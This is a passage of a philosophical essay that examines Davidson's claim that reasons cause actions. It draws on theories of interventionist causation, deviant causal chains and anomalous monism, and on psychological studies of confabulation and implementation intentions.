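These conditions mention causes, so the test can't define causation in terms of something else. According to the encyclopedia, the test is still not viciously circular, because we can check the conditions without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$. The test also doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. For example, we can ask what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull changed. Omissions can also be causes on this account, as when a plant dies but would have lived if the gardener had watered it. Mary's silence therefore raises no special difficulty.

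It is hard to meet all four conditions with a person. We might remove Jess's reason by telling her that her father has gone home. But the news might also cheer her up, and her good mood might affect where she goes. The intervention would then have influenced her behaviour through her mood as well as by removing her reason.

The encyclopedia defines the effect of a change in $X$ relative to background circumstances $B$. It is the value $Y$ would have if an intervention set $X$ to $x$, minus the value it would have if an intervention set $X$ to $x'$:

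$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

The notation $do(x)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ rather than just observing it. When chance is involved, one compares probabilities or averages instead.

An invented example shows how this works. Jess goes to the hospital if she has her reason $R$ and is in good enough spirits, $B$. She also goes if a habit $H$ takes her there, which it does whatever her mood. Let us keep her legs and the buses fixed, so that they belong to the causal field. Suppose that she is in good spirits with probability 0.8 and the habit fires with probability 0.1, and that the two are independent. If we give her the reason, she stays at home only when her spirits are low and the habit doesn't fire:

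$$P(\text{goes} \mid do(R\text{ present})) = 1 - (1-0.8)(1-0.1) = 0.82$$

Without the reason, only the habit can get her there, so the probability is 0.10. The reason therefore raises the probability by 0.72. In general, the increase is $P(B)\times(1-P(H))$, the probability that conditions are favourable and the habit would not have taken her there anyway.

| Good spirits, P(B) | Habit fires, P(H) | Goes with the reason | Goes without it | Effect of the reason |
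|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Her reason is a cause in every row. Her habit and mood also influence what she does, but neither stops the reason from having an influence. The size of its effect varies widely, though the reason stays the same. In the second row she is usually too low to act on it, and in the third she would usually go even without it. So we can't say how strong her reason was without specifying the circumstances. A reason's causal strength also doesn't measure how good the reason is. Davidson relied on this in a later paper to explain how people can act against their own best judgement, because the reason with the most causal power need not be the one they think best.

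The example also shows that the cause we pick out depends on the cases we compare. If we compare only days on which Jess has the reason, it can't explain why she goes on some of them and not others, so we have to look to her mood or the habit. But if we compare her with a neighbour who has the same moods and habits but no sick father, and who stays at home, the reason makes the difference.

### When removing the reason changes nothing

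In the first row, Jess goes to the hospital on an average of 82 out of every 100 days on which she has her reason. On 72 of those 82 days, she is in good spirits and the habit does not fire, so she would have stayed at home without the reason. On 2, she is in low spirits and goes only out of habit. On the other 8, she is in good spirits and the habit also fires, so either the reason or the habit would have been enough, and she would have gone even without the reason.

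Mackie discusses cases of this kind, such as lightning striking a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the same spot, or two bullets from a firing squad passing through a man's heart at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary for the death, given everything else that happened, so neither meets Mackie's conditions for a cause. He accepts this result because people do hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and he thinks we are free to adopt a rule that counts both.

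The legal scholar Richard Wright offers such a rule. It counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider this rule an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. To apply it to the first bullet, we leave the second out of the set. The first bullet and the man's position in front of the rifles are sufficient for his death, but his position alone is not. The same reasoning applies to the second bullet, so both are causes. This seems a better verdict than Mackie's, which implies that neither bullet killed the man.

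In other cases, one sufficient factor takes effect before another can. *Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes two fires advancing on a house. The first burns it down before the second arrives. The first fire is the actual cause of the damage, even though the second would have destroyed the house if the first had not.

On one of the 8 days, Jess's reason might be like either the second bullet or the second fire. Perhaps she went both because she thought of her father and out of habit. Or perhaps she was already on the bus out of habit before she thought of him, in which case she had a good reason to go but did not act on it. In both cases, she would still have gone without the reason. The same ambiguity can arise when a researcher deletes a sentence from a language model's reasoning and gets the same answer.

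We could also block the habit and then remove the reason. If Jess now stays at home, her reason was able to take her to the hospital. But the second fire was also able to burn down the house, so this doesn't settle whether the reason or the habit took her there on the day. We would need to know what happened on the way to settle that, much as Mackie's experts traced the fire through the house. If she was already on the bus when she first thought of her father that day, the habit took her there.

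## Two lines of objection: a "because" that is not causal, and causes that work in the wrong way

If Jess was already on the bus out of habit when she first thought of her father, habit explains why she went to the hospital, rather than her good reason for going. Davidson would call this difference causal. He argued for this by challenging others to find a better account of the "because" in "she went because her father was ill", so his argument loses much of its force if someone can provide one. Several philosophers believe they can. Other critics accept that reasons cause actions but deny that causation is enough, because a reason can cause the behaviour it favours without the person acting for that reason.

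### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe used the term practical knowledge for what people know, without observation, about what they are doing intentionally and why. It differs from other knowledge in what counts as a mistake. If a woman thinks she is writing one word but writes another, the mistake is in the writing, not in the thought.

Kietzmann uses this idea to answer Davidson, proposing that the reason for which someone acts is the one included in her practical knowledge of the action. Amelie wants to see both Carol and Steve, but she knows she is going to Chicago to see Carol. She need not have worked this out beforehand, since people do many things intentionally without deliberating. Being able to give a reason in an argument for the trip does not make it the reason she is going, because she could also have mentioned Steve.

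Davidson thought that people can act intentionally without such knowledge. A man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he is making ten legible copies intentionally. Kietzmann replies, following Michael Thompson, that "he is making ten copies" stays true as long as he can press harder or try again. Only cases with a single chance of success remain a problem, and these seem marginal.

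Self-deception is a harder problem for the appeal to practical knowledge. Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is short of it. He sincerely thinks he is doing so to help her, but he is really doing it to appear generous, so his practical knowledge contains the wrong reason. Davidson can say that Adrian's wish to help justified the gift while his wish to look generous caused it, and that Adrian keeps the two in separate parts of his mind. Kietzmann finds this explanation attractive and accepts that practical knowledge cannot be the whole answer. Some philosophers who believe in practical knowledge also think that it is an ordinary cause of the action. If they are right, it is not a rival to Davidson's view.

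### The story that fits best

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held in his later work that the reason that moved someone is just the one in whose light we best understand the action. A good explanation should match the agent's own understanding and fit the agent's character, opinions and other actions. These can conflict, as they do with Adrian. Suppose his friends point out that he gives money only when somebody is watching, and he comes to agree. Von Wright calls this a conversion. Adrian has rearranged facts he already knew into a picture that fits his life better. He has not discovered a hidden causal link, because on von Wright's view no such link makes the explanation true. Von Wright accepts that nerves and muscles have causes, but he treats those causes as a separate question.

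Queloz finds a similar idea in one of Wittgenstein's lectures. Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student, Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. To decide which, we would ask whether a church steeple was in view, whether Taylor is truthful, and whether he had ever seemed unfriendly.

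William Child, a causalist, replies with an example about birdsong. A listener can tell a garden warbler from a blackcap by the pitch of the song and how sustained it is, without considering what produced it. The songs still have different causes, since different birds produced them. Similarly, we might pick out someone's real reason for acting by its fit with the rest of their life, even though causing the act is what makes it the real reason. Queloz answers that this shows only that the real reason could differ in its causal role from another reason the person had, whereas Davidson needs to show that it must.

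That is fair, but von Wright's view has its own problem. When Adrian changes his mind about the gift, he seems to discover something that was already true when he handed over the money. Von Wright can say only that the old picture fitted fewer of the facts about Adrian's life than the new one. But a vain man can act from kindness once, and then the story that best fits his life is wrong about that occasion.

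Davidson's critics have a stronger case when they ask what the causal claim contributes in practice. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that the claim doesn't help explain how we determine which reasons people act for. Kietzmann makes the same point about Davidson's own theory of how we understand one another. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language or beliefs. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly rational, and looks for the beliefs, desires and meanings that best fit what the speaker does. The interpreter picks the most plausible reason without tracing any causes, and Davidson then adds that this reason was the cause.

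This complaint, like Mark's question about the Dublin conference, concerns only how we find out someone's reason. But the causal claim would matter more if we could change one reason and see whether the action changed, and we can seldom do that with people.

### Eggs for an omelette

People often explain one action by citing a larger one. If someone asks a cook why she is cracking eggs, she may say that she is making omelettes. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, takes such answers at face value. Where Davidson would look for a desire and a belief, Fritts follows Thompson and Eric Wiland in treating the larger activity as the reason. It belongs to a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning whose conclusion is an action:

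- The cook is making omelettes for dinner.
- Cracking eggs is part of making omelettes.
- So she cracks the eggs.

On this view, a reason explains an action through its place in this structure. Fritts compares this to two ice-cream sellers who end up side by side in the middle of a beach. Neither seller could gain by moving, given how the customers are spread out. This explains the sellers' positions without describing how they got there.

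A non-causal account still has to meet Davidson's challenge. Suppose the cook buys eggs when three of her projects need them: the omelettes, an Easter egg hunt and an experiment for a philosophy paper. She may be buying them only for the omelettes. Fritts says that facts about what the cook would do in other circumstances can make this true. For example, she would put the eggs back if her partner phoned to say that they no longer wanted omelettes. If someone asked about the experiment, she would say that she should get around to it.

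Sarah Paul objects that something must explain why the cook would do these things, and that causal processes seem to do so. Fritts replies that standard theories of such "what if" statements do not rely on causal laws. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible world most like ours in which A holds. The reply is correct, but it stays close to causation, because David Lewis used the same sort of statement to define causation, and the test of changing only the reason depends on such statements too. By that test, the cook's plan to make omelettes is a cause of her buying eggs. Fritts answers that causalists like Davidson mean something stronger by "cause", that one event produces another. If we drop that requirement, the two sides disagree about little.

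Fritts also discusses a shopper who visits an egg stand to see someone she has a crush on, but who would have gone for the omelettes if she had known that the person would be away. Fritts gets the right verdict by imagining the crush absent while the omelettes remain a reason she doesn't act on. Someone testing for a cause would do much the same, as we did when we blocked Jess's habit before removing her reason.

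### Considerations, not states of mind

Many recent writers, unlike Davidson, hold that Jess's reason is her father's illness, not her belief that he is ill. Hieronymi (2011) builds an account of explanation on this view in *Reasons for Action*. In her example, Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over.

Davidson identifies reasons with mental states, which makes it hard to see how reasons justify anything. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action: Wittgensteinian and Davidsonian Perspectives*, takes up an old example about arithmetic. Paying attention to a rule may cause a pupil to write down the right sum, but the pupil has to cite the rule itself to justify the sum.

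If reasons are considerations, they are not the mental causes that Davidson took them to be. But as Alvarez (2013) points out in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, explaining an action by a reason may still be a kind of causal explanation.

Erin may be wrong that the meeting has ended, as Jess was wrong when the hospital had already sent her father home. Hieronymi therefore explains Erin's departure by the more complicated fact that Erin treated the end of the meeting as settling the question of whether to leave, in doing so intended to leave, and carried out that intention. This fact can hold even if the meeting is still going on. The explanation also answers Davidson's challenge, because other considerations may have favoured leaving without settling the question for her.

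Hieronymi does not say whether any of this is causal. She accepts that her account may look like an analysis of acting for a reason and not yet an explanation of it. She compares it to saying that a player won a match because she earned more points than her opponent. This is true but not very informative, and any fuller explanation would have to show how she earned them. A causalist can reply that we still need to explain settling a question and carrying out an intention, and can try to do so in causal terms, which Hieronymi's account allows.

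### A wide sense of "causal"

Queloz thinks these philosophers can resist Davidson's challenge, but a simpler argument for causalism survives. When we explain an action by a reason, we explain why something happened. Only a causal explanation can do that, so explanations by reasons must be causal. Someone who rejects this argument has to say either how a reason can explain Jess's trip without explaining why it happened, or how we can explain why an event happened without saying anything about its causes.

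Queloz tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two senses of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, a causal explanation names the causing event or points to it fairly directly, as when we say that the ice melted because someone opened the fridge door. In the wide sense, it need only mention a feature of the situation that is relevant to the cause. A driver's drunkenness explains a crash even if we do not know what happened just before it. Similarly, Ryle's glass broke because it was brittle, although the stone caused the break.

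Explanations by reasons are causal in the wide sense. Jess's reason for her trip is that her father is in intensive care, and that fact is not a cause of the trip. But she believes that he is there and wants to be with him, and these facts about her explain why a phone call from the ward made her leave the house. So Davidson can be right that explaining an action by a reason is causal explanation, even if Wittgenstein is right that reasons are not causes.

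Causalists give up little by accepting this. Kietzmann thinks that Davidson's C2 was always best read as a claim about causal explanation, and Davidson later denied that beliefs and intentions are "little entities lodged in the brain". Amelie's case also still involves causation on the wide sense. She wants to see Carol and she wants to see Steve, and both are facts about her. If only one of these facts explains the trip, something must connect that fact, and not the other, with whatever set her off. Similarly, if the glass had been green as well as brittle, its colour would have had nothing to do with why the stone broke it. The most natural way to understand that difference is causal, so accepting the wide sense supports Davidson on the main point, though he must give up the slogan that reasons are causes.

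### The climber

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

A ruthless climber with the same want and belief might let go on purpose. In both men, the want and belief favour letting go and also cause it, but only the ruthless climber acts for a reason. The test of changing only the reason does not separate them, because neither man would let go if we took away his wish to be rid of the weight. Philosophers call the nervous climber's case a deviant causal chain.

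Another example in the same paper came from Dan Bennett, Davidson's former student. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired for his reason, and the causal chain became deviant only after the shot. We might deal with this case by requiring events to roughly follow the gunman's plan. The climber's case is harder, because the chain goes wrong between his state of mind and the movement of his hand.

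Davidson considered saying that the want and belief must cause the act through a course of practical reasoning. In a later passage that Hieronymi quotes, he explained why he doubted that anyone could spell this out. One would have to describe how people reach decisions when their evidence and desires conflict, which requires notions such as a good reason for believing something. The definition would then rely on ideas very close to the one it was meant to explain.

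Queloz counts this as a promise that causalists have not kept. But the climber is not a counterexample to C2, which gives only a necessary condition for acting for a reason. Hieronymi's account leaves no room for deviance, as she claims, but only because the words "carried out that intention" already exclude the nervous climber, as "caused in the right way" would.

### Guidance and sensitivity

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that we should look at what happens during a movement, not at what came before it. He held that a movement is an action when the person guides it. He meant this as an alternative to causal theories, though causalists have since borrowed from it. A driver who coasts downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. The ruthless climber could likewise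 tighten his hand again if he changed his mind, but the nervous climber has lost control of his hand.

We still have to explain what makes the guidance the person's own. Something in the body also regulates how wide our pupils open, but Frankfurt agreed that widening them is not an action. Guidance also doesn't help with Davidson's original question, since Amelie guides her journey to Chicago whether she is going for Carol or for Steve.

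Christopher Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), and John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), proposed that an action must be sensitive to the content of the state that causes it. If someone intends to reach 30 centimetres across a table, her hand moves about 30 centimetres, and if she had intended to reach 40, it would have moved about 40. Her intention starts the movement, and the details of the movement depend on what she intends. If the ruthless climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, his hand would have opened slowly, but the nervous climber's hand would have slipped in much the same way however he had thought of letting go. Researchers can also look for this kind of dependence between a language model's written reasoning and what it writes next.

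Peacocke himself discussed a counterexample. Suppose a man's brain can no longer control his muscles. A scientist reads the man's intentions from his brain and, each time, decides to stimulate his muscles to produce the intended movement. The movements match the man's intentions exactly, but they seem to be the scientist's doing rather than the man's. Peacocke therefore added that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

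The extra condition seems to exclude too much. If a nurse deliberately holds the two ends of a severed nerve together so that signals can pass, the patient still raises his own arm. Bishop suggested looking instead at who corrects the movement as it unfolds. Information about how it is going must return to the person whose action it is, and not to somebody else. This test correctly counts the patient as acting, and correctly denies that a man acts when a scientist keeps adjusting his arm. But a movement too quick for anyone to correct would seem to pass Bishop's test even if the scientist produced it. Philosophers have not agreed on a complete list of conditions, but sensitivity to content still looks like an important part of the answer, because it explains what is wrong in the climber's case without mentioning acting for a reason.

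### Mental events without mental laws

Sensitivity requires that what a reason is about should affect what happens. Critics have argued that Davidson's own theory of the mind makes this impossible. He set out the theory in "Mental Events" (1970), starting from three principles:

1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. A phone call makes Jess decide to go out, and her decision makes her legs move.
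2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal".
3. No strict law links mental events, described as mental, to physical events or to one another.

These look inconsistent, since Jess's decision causes a movement but there are no strict laws about decisions. Davidson's solution builds on his 1963 reply about laws. He argues that a strict law applies to her decision under a physical description, so the decision is a physical event. He called this view "anomalous monism". It is monism because every event is physical, and it is anomalous because no strict laws apply to mental events as such. The view does not imply that every decision to visit a hospital is the same type of brain event.

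Glock explains why Davidson accepted the third principle. If you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, you ought to prefer tea to water. We rely on standards like this one when we work out what people want. We try to find their preferences broadly consistent, and each preference has to fit with the person's other attitudes. If strict laws tied each preference to a particular brain state, we could be forced to conclude from a brain scan that someone prefers tea to water, even if everything else about her suggested the opposite. We could use those laws to predict the state of her brain, but not to work out what it is rational for her to prefer. Davidson concluded that we use mental and physical descriptions according to such different standards that no strict law could connect them.

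### Whether content does any work

Ernest Sosa gave an example in 1984 that shows the difficulty. Someone fires a gun and kills a man, and the shot is also a loud noise. If the shot and the noise are one event, the loud noise killed him. But its loudness had nothing to do with his death, because he would have died just the same if the gun had had a silencer. The critics think that Davidson makes the mental character of an event like the loudness of the shot. Their argument runs as follows:

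1. An event has the effects it does in virtue of the properties that bring it under a strict law.
2. According to Davidson, mental properties do not bring events under strict laws.
3. So no event has its effects in virtue of its mental properties.

Jess's decision would still cause her trip, but only because it was a certain pattern of activity in her brain. The fact that it was a decision to visit her father would be epiphenomenal, meaning it would have no effects. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1989 that one could shuffle or remove the mental properties of events in Davidson's world without changing any causal relation. This threatens the point of the 1963 paper. Davidson wanted to say that Jess went because of her reason, but what made it that reason would have played no part in causing her trip.

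Davidson's reply in "Thinking Causes" (1993) relied on his earlier view that causation relates events however we describe them. He held that events cause things and their properties do not, so he saw no sense in asking which properties an event acts "in virtue of". The encyclopedia article *Mental Causation* responds that one object can weigh less than another however we describe them, and still do so in virtue of their masses. Similarly, one event could cause another however we describe them, and still do so in virtue of their properties.

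Davidson also appealed to supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* defines as the principle that events with all the same physical properties also have all the same mental properties. Any mental difference between two events therefore comes with a physical difference. Since physical differences affect what an event causes, Davidson thought mental properties do too. He added that they figure in rough laws, even if not in strict ones.

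Kim replied that this was not enough, and the gunshot example suggests why. Two shots that differ in loudness will also differ in some other physical respect, perhaps in the amount of powder, which may affect who dies. It does not follow that the loudness killed anyone. Similarly, supervenience means that mental and physical differences go together, but it does not establish that the mental differences affect what happens.

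According to another reference article, *Anomalous Monism*, the theory is widely criticised but remains one of the most influential in the philosophy of mind. The more promising defence is to reject the claim that only strict laws matter. In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), Jerry Fodor pointed out that the laws of geology also have exceptions, so by the critics' standard, being a mountain would make no difference to what something causes. Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, pecking at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the redness explains the pecking better than the exact shade does. Likewise, Jess's wish to see her father may explain her trip better than the exact state of her brain does, because she would still have gone if her brain had been in a slightly different state that amounted to the same wish.

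A critic can answer that nobody can change Jess's wish while leaving her brain unchanged. Her brain state is also a cause of the trip, so we cannot satisfy Woodward's condition that the other causes stay the same. Woodward replies that the condition was meant for separate factors, and that it makes no sense to hold a brain state fixed while changing a wish that depends on it. This seems right, since we could not change the colour of Yablo's triangle from red to blue while keeping it scarlet. The remaining dispute is over whether a property contributes causally whenever changing it would change the outcome, or only if it also produces the outcome in some stronger sense.

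Hutto argues that only one reading of Davidson's reply keeps anomalous monism stable, and that on this reading it cannot explain the "mysterious connection" between reasons and actions. If causes have their effects however we describe them, we can know that Jess's reason caused her trip without understanding what her father's illness had to do with it. To explain that, a causalist needs something like the condition Peacocke and Bishop proposed, that what Jess does depends on what her reason is about.

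## The claim that reasons are made up afterwards

Davidson assumed that people often act for the reasons they give. Many psychologists doubt this. They think people usually cannot observe what made them act, and produce a reason later to make sense of what they did. Producing a reason afterwards is what "rationalisation" means in everyday speech, though not in Davidson's paper.

The doubt combines several claims:

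- People sometimes misreport the reasons for which they acted.
- The reasons people state never cause the acts they explain.
- Something other than the reason also caused the act.
- The reason came to mind only after the act.

Davidson accepted that people misreport their reasons, as the man who poisons Charles may do. On his causal account, they are wrong about what caused them to act. He could also accept that a reason may be only one of an act's causes.

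C2 would still be true if stated reasons never caused acts, because it covers only the reasons for which people really act. But Davidson also thought that people usually know why they acted, and he would have to give that up.

The claim that reasons are made up afterwards could mean that the reason itself came after the act, or only that the person put it into words then. If Jess did not want to be with her father until after she had left the house, that wish cannot have caused her to leave, so it was not her reason. But she may have wanted to be with him all along and only said so when a nurse asked. Davidson's account allows for this, because a want and a belief can cause an act without the person thinking about either.

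*Who is a Reasoner?* defends a similar view of reasoning, though many philosophers restrict reasoning to conscious, explicit steps. One of its examples, from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, is a diner who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza but suddenly wants no more after one. Without realising it, he is responding to the salt, the greasy look, the thought of an enemy who loves pepperoni, and some arguments against eating meat. His aversion would weaken if the next bite were less salty or if he no longer found the arguments convincing. If he later works out that the salt put him off, he has discovered something that was already affecting him.

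### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

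Suppose one shopper said that she chose the last pair because it felt smoother. It was no smoother, but people can act on false beliefs, as Jess did when her father had already gone home. Position may have made the last pair seem smoother, in which case her belief still caused her choice. Or position may have drawn her to the last pair directly, and she thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked. Her reason is a post-hoc rationalisation only in the second case. We cannot tell from the study which happened, because it measured how position affected people's choices but not how it affected their beliefs as they chose.

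*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics expect introspection to reveal what caused a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. The shopper might know that she compared textures without knowing why the last pair felt smoother. This defends her account of how she decided, but she is still wrong if she says that the pair's position made no difference.

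Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes elsewhere. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". If 10% would have given the target answer anyway, the pairs made the difference for only about half of the students who gave it. A mother's use of Tide may well explain some of the other answers.

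People also reported influences that were not there. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by applying general theories about what usually causes what. Such an explanation is correct when the theory behind it happens to be correct.

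They acknowledged limits to this work. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that the hidden factors may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so people may have been right that something else mattered more.

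### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

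Out of 354 swaps, people noticed only 46 at once, or 13%. Including swaps they later said they had suspected, the total was at most 26%. People did no better when the two faces looked very different. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at once. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so. Hall (2010) reports similar results for taste and smell. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

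Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the swapped face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason, which it could not have been. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Judges who did not know which photographs were swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and false choices.

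Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which people normally make up their explanations and we need special grounds to believe any of them. But two explanations can sound alike and still come about in different ways, just as a witness can describe something she saw and something she imagined with equal confidence. Also, the experimenter swapped the photographs after people had chosen, so we can't learn from the swap what caused their choices. A participant who praised the wrong woman's dark hair may have chosen the blonde because of her smile.

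### Arguments for a settled moral judgement

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) applies a similar idea to morality. In its example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, then remember that the story rules it out. Eventually many say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

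Haidt argues that a quick intuition causes most moral judgements and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, to defend the judgement to other people. In one study he describes, American and Brazilian participants heard about actions such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most said that nobody was harmed but still usually thought the actions were wrong. How much an action would bother them predicted their judgement better than their claims about harm did.

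This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a feeling that predicts a judgement might also be a result of it. Haidt rightly raises the same problem with earlier research, which found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. The researchers concluded that the belief led to the opposition, but the opposition might equally have led to the belief. Haidt presents his own model as plausible, not established. He also allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement in private, though he thinks this is rare, and that one person's arguments can change another person's intuitions.

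Haidt's model conflicts with Davidson's view less than one might expect, because Haidt doubts that conscious *reasoning* causes moral judgements, while Davidson says that *reasons* cause actions. Suppose a neighbour refuses to invite Julie and Mark to dinner because she doesn't want wrongdoers at her table and believes that they did something wrong. This attitude and belief can cause her refusal even if her disapproval began as a flash of disgust. But if she says that she refused because of the risk of inbreeding, and she thought of that risk only afterwards, the reason she states did not cause her refusal.

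### When people know how they chose

More recent experiments suggest that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot, which varied from one choice to the next. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the weights participants reported.

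For homes, the average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For films it was 0.57. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to guess the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Part of the accuracy came from people who considered only one attribute and so just had to name it, but the correlations stayed high without them.

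Morris and colleagues tested whether people could have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices. They showed the same choices to other participants and paid them for accurate guesses of the weights. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in actual weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much. This suggests that the choosers knew something about their choices that observers didn't, probably from introspection.

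The set-up favoured the participants, who saw a clear list of attributes and were told to notice how they were choosing. People also treat a home's size as a reason to rent it, while hardly anyone would treat a stocking's position as a reason to call it the best. So people may be good at judging how much weight they gave to considerations they had in mind and still miss influences they would never have regarded as reasons. Even with these advantages, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

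### Making a plan and acting on it

If people's thoughts about what to do were always by-products, getting them to form new intentions would not change how they acted. Surveys cannot settle this, because something else might cause both the intention and the act. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore draws on 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. According to Prestwich (2015), a medium-to-large change in intentions led to a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

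Gollwitzer and Sheeran, in *Implementation Intentions*, consider this a disappointing result. In surveys, people's intentions account for 28% of the variation in their behaviour, but in the experiments the treatment accounted for only 3%. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the experiments did not take people from no intention to a firm one. The survey figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. If that correlation were entirely causal, raising intentions by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) would raise the behaviour by 0.53 standard deviations. A medium-to-large change in intentions is conventionally between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, so it should change behaviour by about 0.27 to 0.42. The 3% corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so the experiments fit the surveys fairly well, though some treatments may also have affected behaviour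 in ways other than by changing intentions.

An intention has more effect when people also plan how to act on it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran study if-then plans, such as "If it is 5pm on Monday, then I will jog home from work". Across 94 studies, with over 8,000 participants according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), people who made such plans did an average of 0.65 standard deviations better than people who had only the goal. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one.

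That is probably too optimistic. The Behavioral Scientist reports a 2024 review of 642 tests by Sheeran and colleagues, in which the average effect was 0.36 for all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the overall figure to 0.15, which is still above zero.

The content of the plan also seems to matter. In one experiment, people who had planned exactly how they would collect a coupon were quicker to recognise words connected with its location, such as "corridor", and more likely to collect it than people who only had the goal of doing so. This is some evidence of the sensitivity to content that Peacocke and Bishop required of an action.

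Gollwitzer and Sheeran also report that people with such plans need not consciously intend to act when the moment comes. A woman who planned on Sunday to jog home on Monday may set off without thinking about her plan. The plan still helped to cause the run, even if she remembers it only when someone asks her along the way why she is running. In 2011, Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs reviewed experiments that manipulated conscious thought and similarly found strong evidence that it affects behaviour, often indirectly and after a delay.

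These studies refute the claim that conscious thoughts about what to do never cause actions. They give less support to the explanations people offer afterwards, because the researchers created the plans beforehand and knew what they were. The shopper with the stockings made no such plan, so the studies don't show whether smoothness was really her reason.

### How far Davidson's distinction helps

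Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it explains why finding another cause of an action is not enough to discredit the reason. A sceptic would have to show that the shopper's belief about smoothness played no part in her choice, for example because she formed it after choosing.

A defender of Davidson can add that calling a reason "merely a rationalisation" implies a contrast with reasons that cause actions. That contrast is part of what the accusation means, but it doesn't prove that such reasons exist, just as understanding what a unicorn would be doesn't prove that there are unicorns. The studies of plans and the participants who cited a smile that only their original choice had are better evidence that some reasons cause actions. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people are sometimes right about what influenced them.

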